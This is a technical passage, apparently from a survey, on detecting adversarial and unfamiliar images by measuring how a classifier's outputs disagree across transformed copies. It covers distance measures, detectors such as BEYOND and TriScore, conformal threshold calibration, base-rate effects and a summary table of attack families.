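$$\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x_k)\big) = \sum_j p_j(x)\,\ln\frac{p_j(x)}{p_j(x_k)}$$

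When the model is almost certain of its prediction on the original, the KL divergence is roughly the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the same class on the transformed copy. If that probability falls to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.69, and if it falls to 0.01, about 4.6. The corresponding L1 distances are 1.0 and 1.98. KL divergence therefore separates severe disagreements more widely than L1 distance, which has a maximum of 2.

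In 2019 results on a single ImageNet classifier, Bahat and colleagues report an AUROC close to 1 against C&W attacks made without knowledge of the detector. They then raised an attack setting that makes the classifier more confident in its wrong answers. The perturbations hardly grew and the detector's AUROC stayed close to 1, but two rival detectors, one based on softmax confidence and the other on repeated runs with dropout, did much worse.

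KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Between the vectors (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.64 in one direction and 1.61 in the other. It becomes infinite if a view gives zero probability to a class that had nonzero probability for the original, so code must set a small minimum for the probabilities.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each vector with their average, $m$:

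$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever vector comes first, and it never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. For the two vectors above it is 0.19. Gursoy and Mansard average it over a mirrored view and a cropped view. They prefer it to the label measure, which changes only when the top class does, and to the variance of the entropy across views. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so it is the same for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), even though the prediction has reversed. In their ablations, the Jensen-Shannon score did better than these simpler measures.

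All these distances also depend on the softmax temperature $T$. Some detectors divide the logits by $T$ before computing probabilities. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability in each vector moves to one class, and the average L1 distance becomes twice the label measure. As $T$ grows, the probabilities in each vector become more equal, and all the distances shrink toward zero. Gursoy and Mansard choose the temperature using only normal images, by minimizing the variance of their standardized score.

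The choice of formula may matter less than the variety of formulas suggests. Bahat and colleagues say that Jensen-Shannon divergence and squared distance behave much like KL divergence in their detector. When Kalita and Singh replaced the confidence term in their score with total variation, the AUROC for finding ordinary mistakes rose only from 0.819 to 0.828, still below the 0.876 that softmax confidence scored on the same task.

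### Why flat predictions agree with each other

A weakness of probability distances is that they can be small for unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. *iDECODe* points out that KL divergence may be low on a familiar image because the model has learned to respond alike to all the views, but it may also be low on an unfamiliar image because the model gives nearly equal probability to every class each time, so its outputs are similar. KL divergence performed relatively poorly in the *iDECODe* experiments.

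A detector based on KL divergence can flag a normal image before an unfamiliar one, even when only the unfamiliar image's label changes on a transformed copy. Suppose a model with ten classes gives an unfamiliar image a probability of 0.14 for one class and 0.09 for another, with the rest shared equally among the other eight. If the first two probabilities swap on the copy, the label changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.022. If a normal image's top class falls from 0.95 to 0.80, with the remainder spread evenly, the label stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.094, about four times as high.

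Kalita and Singh observed the same effect in a whole model. They stopped training a classification layer after 50 steps, when it classified 79% of images correctly but its average confidence was only 26%. Its consistency score was almost as high as a fully trained layer's (0.945 against 0.955), and total variation did not expose the undertrained layer either.

*iDECODe* gives the squared difference between outputs as an example measure. If the outputs are probabilities, that difference also shrinks when the predictions are flat. Another of its designs trains the model to predict which transformation it has received and uses the prediction error as the score. With four possible rotations, a flat guess has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 4$, or 1.39, while a correct guess with 95% probability has a loss of 0.05, so a flat response now counts as suspicious. This design requires extra training.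 Checking softmax confidence as well is a safeguard that takes less compute, since a single forward pass is enough to reveal a low top probability, such as 0.14.

### Distances between embeddings

A detector can also compare representations from inside the model. For embeddings $r(x)$ and $r(x_k)$ at a chosen layer, the usual measure is the cosine distance:

$$d_{\cos}(x, x_k) = 1 - \frac{r(x) \cdot r(x_k)}{\lVert r(x) \rVert\,\lVert r(x_k) \rVert}$$

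It is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed.

An invented example shows how embedding distance differs from the output measures. The embeddings are two-dimensional and have length one, so the distance between two of them depends only on the angle between them. The final layer chooses between panda and gibbon, with a logit gap of ten times the sine of the embedding's angle to the decision boundary. A normal but difficult panda photograph lies 6 degrees from the boundary, and the model gives "panda" a probability of 74%. An attacked panda image lies 57 degrees from the boundary on the other side, and the model gives "gibbon" a probability of 99.98%.

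| Input | Angle of view from original | Cosine distance | Probability of original class | Label on view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (panda) | 5° | 0.004 | 0.54 | panda |
| Normal (panda) | −5° | 0.004 | 0.87 | panda |
| Normal (panda) | 8° | 0.010 | 0.41 | gibbon |
| Normal (panda) | 4° | 0.002 | 0.59 | panda |
| Attacked (gibbon) | 40° | 0.234 | 0.95 | gibbon |
| Attacked (gibbon) | 55° | 0.426 | 0.59 | gibbon |
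| Attacked (gibbon) | 10° | 0.015 | 0.999 | gibbon |
| Attacked (gibbon) | 60° | 0.500 | 0.37 | panda |

Averaging each measure over the four views gives:

| Measure | Normal input | Attacked input |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels changed | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change in confidence | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| L1 distance | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| KL divergence | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.026 | 0.12 |
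| Cosine distance | 0.005 | 0.294 |

The label measure is the same for both inputs. The normal image's label changed because the image was close to the boundary, while the attacked image's label changed because the image moved a long way. The probability measures separate the two inputs to varying degrees. The cosine distance is about 59 times as large for the attacked input, because it measures only the movement, regardless of where the boundary is.

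Embedding distance can also mislead because it ignores the decision boundary. If a view of the attacked image lay at −60 degrees, its cosine distance would again be 0.5, yet the model would be slightly more certain of "gibbon" than before. In a real network with thousands of dimensions, an embedding can move in many directions without affecting the answer, and mirroring or cropping a normal photograph may well move its embedding in some of them. In Kalita and Singh's tests, embedding distance detected uninformed attacks better than the other scores compared, but it did worse than softmax confidence on unfamiliar data.

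### Combining the views

The simplest rule is to average over the views. A sum gives the same ranking if the number of views, K, is fixed. *iDECODe* sums over randomly drawn transformations, on the reasoning that an unfamiliar input may behave like a normal one under one transformation but is less likely to do so under many.

With six views, a large distance in only one of them adds just a sixth of its value to the mean. The maximum keeps the full value, but a large distance that arises by chance in any view also raises it. If each view exceeded some limit on 5% of normal images, independently of the others, at least one of the six would exceed it on 26%. The maximum therefore needs a higher threshold than a single view to keep the same false-positive rate.

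Taking the maximum also requires comparable views. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression flips far more labels than a contrast change does, so an unadjusted maximum over the two would mostly reflect the JPEG view. One remedy is to standardize each view's distance, using its mean and standard deviation on normal images, before taking the maximum. Gursoy and Mansard standardize in the same way when they combine disagreement with their other two signals. They also set a minimum for the standard deviation so that a signal that hardly varies on normal images does not produce enormous scores.

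Pairwise dispersion leaves the original out and averages the distance between every pair of views:

$$D_{\text{pair}}(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{j<k} d(x_j, x_k)$$

Pairwise dispersion among the views can miss an attack. If every view of an attacked image recovers the true class, the views agree with each other and differ only from the original. If all four views pointed in the same direction, 50 degrees from the original, their mean cosine distance from the original would be 0.357 and their pairwise dispersion would be zero.

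Averaging the views' embeddings first and then measuring the distance from the original has the opposite fault. Views at 60 and −60 degrees average to a vector that points exactly along the original, so a large scatter scores zero. For the example above, the four rules give:

| Rule | Normal input | Attacked input |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from original | 0.005 | 0.294 |
| Largest distance from original | 0.010 | 0.500 |
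| Mean distance between pairs of views | 0.010 | 0.147 |
| Distance from original to average view | 0.001 | 0.251 |

Any of these measures would separate these two inputs. The mean distance from the original is a sensible default because it avoids both problems just described.

A detector can also learn how to combine the copies' outputs. To detect ordinary mistakes, Bahat and colleagues sort the original's logits from highest to lowest, put each copy's logits in the same class order, keep the first few from each, and feed them all to a small neural network. Sorting makes the network's input independent of which class scored highest. They do not use this network to detect attacks, because an attacker who can fool a classifier may also be able to fool a learned detector.

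### Choosing a layer and a scale

The choice of layer determines which differences between the copies are measured. Logits reflect only changes that affect the class scores, while the layer just before them also keeps other information about the image. Early layers respond mainly to edges and textures in particular places, so they are poorly suited to comparing shifted or mirrored copies. This literature seems to lack a direct comparison of layers under otherwise equal conditions. The layer before the logits is a reasonable place to start, and the calibration set can be used to measure how much its features differ between copies of normal images.

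Normalization matters too. Cosine distance ignores length, so the embeddings (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have a distance of zero, although the second is a tenth as strong. Euclidean distance between them is 4.5. If a transformation mostly weakens the response without redirecting it, cosine distance will not register the change. When both vectors have length one, the choice makes no difference to how two views rank, because

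$$\lVert a - b \rVert_2^2 = 2\,(1 - a \cdot b)$$

Rescaling a layer's activations can change the raw Euclidean distance between them without changing the classifier's answers. Gursoy and Mansard describe this problem for another of their signals. Dividing by the standard deviation on normal images cancels a uniform rescaling. Kalita and Singh left logit displacement out of their composite score because it has no upper limit and depends on the scale of the logits.

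Many layers also produce activations that are never negative and share a large common part, which makes all embeddings look alike. The vectors (11, 10) and (10, 11) have a cosine distance of only 0.0045. After subtracting the common part (10, 10), they are at right angles and the distance is 1. Subtracting the average embedding of normal images can make differences easier to see, but it also amplifies noise for inputs close to that average.

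### BEYOND, a detector built on a second encoder

*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2024) presents BEYOND, the most developed design based on representations. BEYOND takes its representations from a second network rather than from the classifier it protects. This network is an encoder trained without labels, by self-supervised learning. The encoder, SimSiam, learned to give similar representations to different augmented copies of the same picture, which is close to the property a disagreement detector needs.

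Two small networks take the encoder's output. One is a single layer that predicts a class and is trained while the encoder stays fixed. The other has three layers and produces the representation used for comparison.

1. Make 50 views by combining mirroring, cropping, color changes and conversion to gray. A fixed random seed makes these the same on every run.
2. Run the classifier on the original to obtain its label.
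3. Run the encoder on the original and all 50 views.
4. Count the views for which the encoder's predicted class equals the classifier's label for the original. This is the label consistency.
5. Count the views whose representation has a cosine similarity to the original's above a cutoff. This is the representation similarity.
6. Flag the input if either count is too low.

He and colleagues set the thresholds using only normal images, to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the two-dimensional example, a cosine cutoff of 0.9 would count all four views of the normal input as similar, but only one of the four views of the attacked input. Counting loses detail that averaging keeps, but it prevents a single extreme view from determining the result.

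The direction of the inequality in step 5 is worth checking before implementing this. The published algorithm counts a view when its "cos" is below the cutoff, which would flag the most stable inputs if "cos" meant cosine similarity. According to a footnote, though, the paper's cosine metric falls as similarity rises, and the text of the earlier version, He, Yang and colleagues (2022), describes counting views whose similarity is above the cutoff.

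The label count compares two different networks, so it can be low even if the transformations have no effect. On ImageNet, the classifier was right on 80.9% of normal images and the encoder's class layer on 68.3%, so the two must disagree on at least 12.6% of normal images before any transformation. To keep false alarms at 5%, the label threshold has to let many of these images through. On CIFAR-10, where the accuracies were 91.5% and 90.7%, the problem could be much smaller.

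#### Why attacked images should stand out

He and colleagues support the design with a linear approximation. Let $f$ be the encoder, $J$ its matrix of derivatives at the normal image $x$, $\delta$ the attacker's perturbation and $W$ a transformation, treated as a linear map. Then

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$$

Training has made $f(Wx)$ close to $f(x)$, and they assume that the derivatives are close as well, so

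$$f\big(W(x + \delta)\big) \approx f(x) + JW\delta$$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves $J\delta - JW\delta$. The distance between the attacked image and its view is then at least

$$\lVert J\delta \rVert - \lVert JW\delta \rVert$$

For a normal image, $\delta$ is zero and the distance is close to zero. An attacked image stands out if the transformation weakens the perturbation's effect. If the effect has size 10 before the transformation and 4 after it, the distance is at least 6. If the effect is still 9.5 afterwards, we can only be sure that the distance is at least 0.5.

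He and colleagues assume this weakening, citing earlier work on augmentation, so their derivation shows how the detector could work but does not prove that it must. They also assume that a perturbation made for the classifier has a large effect on the encoder. If the effect is small, the label count can still detect the attack, because the encoder's class layer may give the true class for most views while the classifier gives the wrong one.

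They also derived a condition for choosing transformations, which limits how sensitive the encoder's prediction may be to a perturbation after the transformation. On 1,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, rotation met this condition 99.9% of the time, color changes 99.0%, resizing 74.0%, cropping 40.7% and mirroring 25.9%. A detector using rotation, color changes and resizing had an average AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.926 for one using grayscale conversion, cropping and the two kinds of flip. The condition concerns the encoder's sensitivity rather than whether the perturbation survives, so color changes can rank high even though brightening an image leaves a perturbation's pattern intact.

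Mixing in a second image is a poor way to make the transformed copies. On CIFAR-10, CutMix, which pastes in part of another picture, gave an average AUROC of at most 0.952, and Mixup, which blends two whole pictures, gave at most 0.899. The standard set of transformations reached 0.991. He et al. explain that mixing also changes the representations of normal images.

#### Detection results from 2024

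Against attackers who did not know about the detector, BEYOND had an AUROC of 0.989 to 0.993 on CIFAR-10. The attacks included FGSM, C&W, PGD (many small steps from a random start) and AutoAttack (several attacks combined). On ImageNet, BEYOND reached 0.976 against FGSM, 0.963 against PGD and 0.955 against C&W. LNG, a detector that builds a graph of similar stored images, did slightly better against FGSM and PGD on ImageNet when its training data included those attacks. When C&W was the only attack in its training data, its AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.631, compared with 0.993 for BEYOND, which needs no attack examples.

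The shares of attacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate are less flattering. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, they were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86% | 90% | 61% |
| PGD | 83% | 86% | 90% |
| C&W | 91% | 92% | 77% |
| AutoAttack | 93% | 91% | 84% |

About one in six PGD images went undetected on CIFAR-10, as did nearly four in ten FGSM images on ImageNet. The AUROC figures come from different classifiers and, for FGSM and PGD, different budgets, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, an AUROC near 0.99 does not mean that a detector will catch 99% of attacks.

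Detection depended on the encoder. Among the five tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against PGD ranged from 0.893 for DeepCluster v2 to 0.983 for MoCo v3. He and colleagues attribute the weaker results of DeepCluster v2 and a similar method, SwAV, to their training, which pulls each image toward the center of a cluster but does not directly pull its copies together. Detection improved with more transformed copies up to about 50, then leveled off. The full procedure takes 51 passes through the encoder and one through the classifier. Its label and similarity checks are meant to place conflicting demands on an attacker who knows about them.

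### AEGIS and its five instability measures

*AEGIS* (June 2026) combines several measures and leaves a trained classifier to weigh them. It makes ten random views with flips, small geometric distortions, brightness changes, motion blur, masked patches and JPEG compression, and computes five numbers:

- the share of views whose label differs from the original's
- the share of views that disagree with the most common label among the views
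- the cosine similarity between the original's features and the views' average features at an early layer
- the same similarity at a middle layer
- the average entropy of the predictions.

The first two numbers differ when the views agree with each other but not with the original. If all ten views are labeled "panda" and the original is labeled "gibbon", the first is 1 and the second is 0. If the views scatter over many classes, both are high. Entropy measures how flat the predictions are rather than how much they disagree, so ten identical flat predictions have high entropy. It is useful alongside the other measures because probability distances don't detect these flat responses.

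The early-layer similarity is more doubtful. Flipping and distorting an image shifts its feature maps, so averaging them across views blurs them even for normal images. *AEGIS* does not report how well each of the five measures works alone, so it is unclear whether this one helps.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and pictures 64 pixels wide, the full system had an AUROC of 0.921. Without the five measures it had 0.887, so they account for a modest part of the result. Another component learned from examples of the same five kinds of attack used in the test, an advantage that a pure disagreement detector lacks. It is also unclear how the final classifier learned to sort inputs into one normal and five attack categories, because *AEGIS* states that it trained on normal images only, which would give it no examples of attacks.

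## Setting the alarm threshold

The simplest rule uses only normal inputs and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration images, this is the 950th smallest score. The detector flags any later input that scores higher, including about 5% of normal inputs.

Gursoy and Mansard recommend this rule for running their detector at a fixed threshold. *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (2020) also takes its threshold from a percentile of normal images. Its detector compares a classifier's label for an image with the labels for copies in altered styles. In its tests, normal images kept their label on almost all copies and attacked images kept theirs on fewer than 20%, so the exact percentile hardly mattered. Most detectors have no such gap, so the choice of threshold determines how many attacks the detector misses.

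Setting the threshold on images the model was trained on can produce many more false alarms than intended. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. The false-alarm rate was 19.4% with thresholds set on training data, compared with 10.0% with thresholds set on held-out test data. These detectors scored feature vectors rather than disagreement, but a disagreement detector probably has the same problem, because a network's responses to transformed copies tend to vary less for images it was trained on.

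The label measure takes only a few values, so it can't match every target false-alarm rate. Suppose there are six views, and 90% of calibration images score 0, 6% score 1/6 and 4% score higher. Flagging scores above 1/6 gives a 4% false-alarm rate and flagging scores of 1/6 or more gives 10%, so no threshold gives 5%.

### Why known attacks are a poor guide

If the threshold is chosen to best separate normal images from a collection of attacked ones, its position depends on which attacks are in the collection. Suppose 5% of normal images score above 0.30, one attack produces scores around 0.80, and another produces scores around 0.35. A threshold tuned on the first attack might end up at 0.55, which would separate the tuning data almost perfectly but miss nearly every image from the second attack. A threshold of 0.30, the 95th percentile of normal scores, would catch most images from both.

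*iDECODe* collects results showing that a detector tuned on one attack can do badly on another. A detector that combines density estimates with the model's uncertainty, trained on FGSM images, had an AUROC of 0.835 on FGSM but 0.162 on BIM, even though BIM is little more than FGSM repeated in small steps. Two other detectors trained on FGSM stayed above 0.95 on BIM but fell to 0.72 and 0.78 on DeepFool, which looks for a small change that crosses the nearest decision boundary. All three learned their whole scoring rule from FGSM images. Tuning only a threshold should do less damage, because it doesn't change how the detector ranks inputs.

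The same caution applies to FPR@95, a common benchmark figure that gives the false-alarm rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the bad inputs. Gursoy and Mansard note that the bad inputs determine this threshold, so it generally differs from one set on normal data. Nobody can set it in advance for an unseen attack.

### Conformal calibration, step by step

Conformal calibration makes a small correction to the percentile rule and in return gives a provable bound on false alarms. *iDECODe* applies it to scores from random transformations:

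1. Hold back k normal images from training. For CIFAR-10, the split was 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for calibration.
2. For each calibration image, draw n transformations at random.
3. Measure the model's error under each transformation, for instance the squared change in its output, and add up the n errors. Store the k sums, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$.
4. When a test input arrives, draw n fresh transformations from the same distribution and compute its sum, $\alpha$, in the same way.
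5. Compute the p-value:

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i \geq \alpha\} + 1}{k + 1}$$

6. Flag the input if $p$ is below the chosen level $\varepsilon$.

Suppose there are 99 calibration scores and 2 of them are at least as large as the test score. Then $p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03$, which is below a level of 0.05, so the detector flags the input. If 7 were at least as large, $p$ would be 0.08 and the input would pass.

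The 1 added to the numerator counts the test input itself, so the p-value is always at least $1/(k+1)$. With 99 calibration images, the minimum is 0.01, so a detector that flags only inputs with $p < 0.01$ would never flag anything. The correction is tiny for larger calibration sets. With 1,000 images and a level of 5%, it moves the threshold from the 950th smallest score to the 951st.

#### Why the bound holds

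The proof rests on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the scores would not change their joint probability distribution. If the test input is normal, it and the 99 calibration images are 100 draws from the same source. Each of them gets its own random transformations from the same distribution, and the same formula turns them into a score. Nothing sets the test input apart, so its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The p-value is 0.05 or less only if the score is among the five highest, which has a probability of 5/100. In general, when no two scores are equal,

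$$P(p \leq \varepsilon) = \frac{\lfloor \varepsilon (k+1) \rfloor}{k+1} \leq \varepsilon$$

*iDECODe* flags only p-values strictly below $\varepsilon$, so in this example it would flag the four highest ranks and have a false-alarm rate of 4%. Ties can only lower the false-alarm rate, because the formula counts calibration scores equal to the test score along with those above it. Kalita and Singh use the same argument about ranks to certify, from a single forward pass, that a prediction will probably survive mild transformations.

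The proof holds for any network and any shape of score distribution, as long as calibration and test inputs are treated identically. It does not hold if, for example, the detector uses five views for calibration and ten in production, or if someone tries several scores on the calibration set and keeps whichever gives the most convenient threshold.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound does not guarantee that a detector catches attacks. A detector that ignored the image and drew a random number would satisfy it while flagging only 5% of attacks, the same share as of other inputs. Under the same kind of bound, the AUROC of *iDECODe* ranged from 0.78 on CIFAR-100 to almost 1 on pictures of scenery.

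An average false-alarm rate of 5% can hide a much higher rate in one class. For example, with ten equally common classes, the average is 5% if nine have a rate of 2% and the tenth has a rate of 32%. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each predicted class, but with ten classes this takes about ten times as many images for the same precision.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a user has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain how far the real false-alarm rate can stray. For continuous scores, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $k + 1 - \ell$, where $\ell$ is $\varepsilon(k+1)$ rounded down. Its standard deviation, in percentage points, is:

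| Calibration images | Target of 5% | Target of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 999 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 9,999 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With 99 calibration images and a target of 5%, the chance that the real false-alarm rate exceeds 8% is nearly one in ten. With 999 images, it is far below one in a thousand. Bates and colleagues also show how to enlarge the p-values so that the false-alarm rate stays within the target for a given share of calibration sets. With 1,000 images and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, so the detector catches somewhat fewer abnormal inputs.

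The bound relies on future normal inputs coming from the same source as the calibration set. If a new camera takes noisier pictures, disagreement may rise on all of them and increase the false-alarm rate. The safest fix is to collect recent inputs, have people confirm that they are normal, and calibrate again.

Recalibrating without human checks has a hard limit. Balachandran proves that unlabeled inputs alone cannot show whether a rise in high scores comes from harmless drift or from bad inputs that resemble unusual normal ones. In the worst case, a procedure that holds false alarms at $\varepsilon$ through drift can catch at most this share of bad inputs:

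$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\pi + \varepsilon(1 - \pi)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of bad inputs. If $\varepsilon$ is 10% and $\pi$ is 5%, the ceiling is 69%. Balachandran also offers a recalibration procedure that kept false alarms to 4.2% on average across the drifted tests and retained a median of 67% of the detections an ideal threshold would have made.

Updating a detector using the inputs it flags can make it perform worse than if it were left unchanged. In the same experiments, some detectors stored the inputs with the highest unfamiliarity scores as examples of bad data. When bad inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored examples were normal, and the AUROC fell by 0.163 on average.

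### Adding other scores without attack examples

Disagreement between copies misses some inputs that other scores catch, such as those for which the model gives the same flat prediction on every copy. Scores can be combined by giving each its own threshold and flagging an input that exceeds any of them, but the false alarms then add up, as they do when a detector takes the largest distance over several views. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) combines three anomaly detectors this way and acknowledges that the individual bounds give no joint guarantee.

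TriScore, the detector of Gursoy and Mansard, merges three scores into one before setting a threshold. Besides the Jensen-Shannon disagreement, it uses an energy score, which is high when the logits contain little evidence for any class, and a boundary score, which is high when a small change in the features would be enough to close the margin. These have different units, so each raw score $s_j$ is first standardized with its mean and standard deviation on normal images:

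$$u_j = \frac{s_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

A plain average of the three values would dilute a strong signal from only one of them. TriScore therefore uses a gate, a rule that sets the weights separately for each input. It measures how far each standardized score exceeds a percentile $\kappa_j$ of its values on normal images, and turns the excesses into weights:

$$r_j = \max(0,\, u_j - \kappa_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{r_j / 0.6}}{\sum_i e^{r_i / 0.6}}, \qquad S = \sum_j w_j u_j$$

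The percentile is the 90th for the energy score and the 70th for the other two. If no score exceeds its percentile, the weights are equal, so $S$ is the plain average.

Suppose an input has standardized scores of 0.2 for energy, 0.5 for the boundary score and 3.0 for disagreement. If the scores on normal images follow a bell curve, the percentiles are 1.28, 0.52 and 0.52, so only disagreement exceeds its percentile, by 2.48. Disagreement gets a weight of 0.97, and the combined score is 2.92. A plain average would be 1.23, which many normal images might reach.

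The gate also raises the scores of normal images on which one signal happens to be high, so the combined score needs its own threshold. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which also merges several scores, splits the calibration set in two, using one part to fit the component scores and the other to set the threshold for the combined score. Using the same images for both steps would break their exchangeability with new inputs, because only the calibration images would have influenced the scoring formula.

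On four ImageNet networks and ten uninformed attacks, the gate raised the average AUROC from 0.619 for equal weights to 0.658. On unfamiliar images, it made almost no difference (0.827 against 0.829). The result does not depend much on the gate's settings. Across 48 combinations of percentiles and softness (the 0.6 in the formula), the AUROC on attacks changed by at most 0.012 on any network. Some of the benefit comes from combining different kinds of score. Merging three existing detectors by rank gave an AUROC of 0.668 on the same attacks, though one of the three has to search the stored features of 1.28 million training images.

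### When attacks are rare

Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false if attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of normal inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, it raises on average 0.95 real alarms and 499.95 false ones, so about one alarm in 527 is real.

In symbols, with $\pi$ for the share of attacks, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

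$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Perfect detection would barely help, since one alarm in 501 would then be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more. With detection held at 95%, the number of alarms for each real one is:

| False-alarm rate | 1 attack in 10,000 | 1 attack in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 527 | 6.2 |
| 1% | 106 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 11.5 | 1.1 |

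The lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold also catches fewer attacks.

Neglecting this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

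Standard tests don't reveal the problem because they usually contain about as many bad inputs as normal ones, and at that ratio 95% of the example detector's alarms would be real. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) argues that validation on data full of bad inputs gives almost no evidence about how many alarms will be real where bad inputs are rare. Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them. Several detectors in that comparison also flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones, so calibrating on easy pictures would make the alarms look more reliable than they are.

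The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs at or below a chosen level $q$, and Bates and colleagues prove that it can be used with conformal p-values. It sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th smallest is at most $jq/m$, and flags the inputs with the $j$ smallest p-values. If one of 10,000 inputs is an attack and $q$ is 10%, the attack would need a p-value of 0.00001. That takes at least 99,999 calibration images, and the attack has to score higher than every one of them.

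Unfamiliar inputs may be far more common than attacks, in which case a larger share of flags will be correct. If 2% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector catches only half of them while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar inputs, about one flag in six is correct.

### Choosing a response

Whether a response to an alarm is worthwhile depends on what share of alarms are real. In the example, only one alarm in 527 is real, so catching an attack must be worth more than 526 times what a false alarm costs. If a false alarm costs 50 cents, the attack would have to do more than $263 of damage. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly argues that, for fraudulent calls, a callback before a large transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to make up a larger share of the inputs.

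**Rejecting** the input inconveniences honest users more than any other response. A service with 10,000 inputs a day would turn away about 500 of them to stop roughly one attack. This may be acceptable for a door lock that also takes a key, but hardly for a photo search.

**Asking for a new input** is much cheaper. An honest user takes another photograph, which may well pass if the problem was blur or bad light, but an attacker also gets another try. If the detector catches 95% of attempts independently, an attacker with three tries gets at least one past it 14% of the time, so the service should limit retries. Repeated flags are also evidence of an attack. Under the same assumption of independence, each flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 19, so three in a row raise the probability from 0.01% to about 41%. The real figure would be lower, because a picture that is hard for the model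 is likely to be flagged again. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma: acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It analyzes policies based on waiting times.

**Sending the input to a person** works only if reviewers have time to check every flag. At 30 seconds each, 500 flags take more than four hours a day. Drawing on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, Axelsson expects most operators to stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. No such experiments existed in computer security at the time. The attacked panda from the opening example looks normal, so a reviewer asked whether anything is wrong with the picture will let it through. It is better for the reviewer to name the object without seeing the model's answer, and then to compare the two.

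A detector can also use two thresholds. A p-value of 0.05 or less could trigger a request for a new photograph, and one of 0.005 or less could send the input to a reviewer. The reviewer would receive about 50 normal pictures a day instead of 500. The stricter threshold needs at least 199 calibration images to flag anything, and several thousand to keep the reviewer's workload predictable.

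## Testing against attacks that ignore the detector

A detector's first test should use attacks aimed only at the classifier. This test is easy because the attacker does not try to keep the model's responses to the transformed copies in agreement. Disagreement between those responses is a good sign of an attack on small image models. On ImageNet, detection results range from nearly perfect to barely better than guessing, and part of that spread may come from how researchers ran the tests.

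### The attack families

| Family | Goal | Size of change | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step (FGSM) | Raise the classifier's error in one step | Fixed cap per pixel | Gradients, so the network's weights |
| Iterated (BIM, PGD) | Raise the error in many small steps; PGD starts from a random point | Fixed cap per pixel | Gradients |
| Minimal-change (DeepFool, C&W) | Find the smallest change that alters the answer | As small as possible, with no preset cap | Gradients |
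| Query-only (Square) | Try colored squares at random positions and keep those that help | Fixed cap | The model's output scores |
| Patch (masked PGD) | Cause an error by altering one region | Large inside the region, none outside | Gradients |
| Ensemble (AutoAttack) | Run several attacks, including a self-tuning PGD and Square | Fixed cap | Gradients |

Aldahdooh and colleagues describe attackers who know the training data but not the network. Instead of querying the network, these attackers train a substitute, alter images to fool it, and rely on those images fooling the original too. Attackers can also aim for a particular wrong class, which usually takes a larger perturbation and succeeds less often.

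The attack families differ in how far past the decision boundary they leave an image. DeepFool stops just across it, so the wrong class leads by very little. PGD keeps taking steps after the predicted class has changed, so the wrong class may end up with a very large lead. C&W has a confidence setting that controls the size of the lead. An image just past the boundary should be easy to detect, since the model's confidence is low and a light blur may change the prediction back. An image deep inside the wrong class resembles one that the model classifies easily and with high confidence.

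### PGD on 14 small networks

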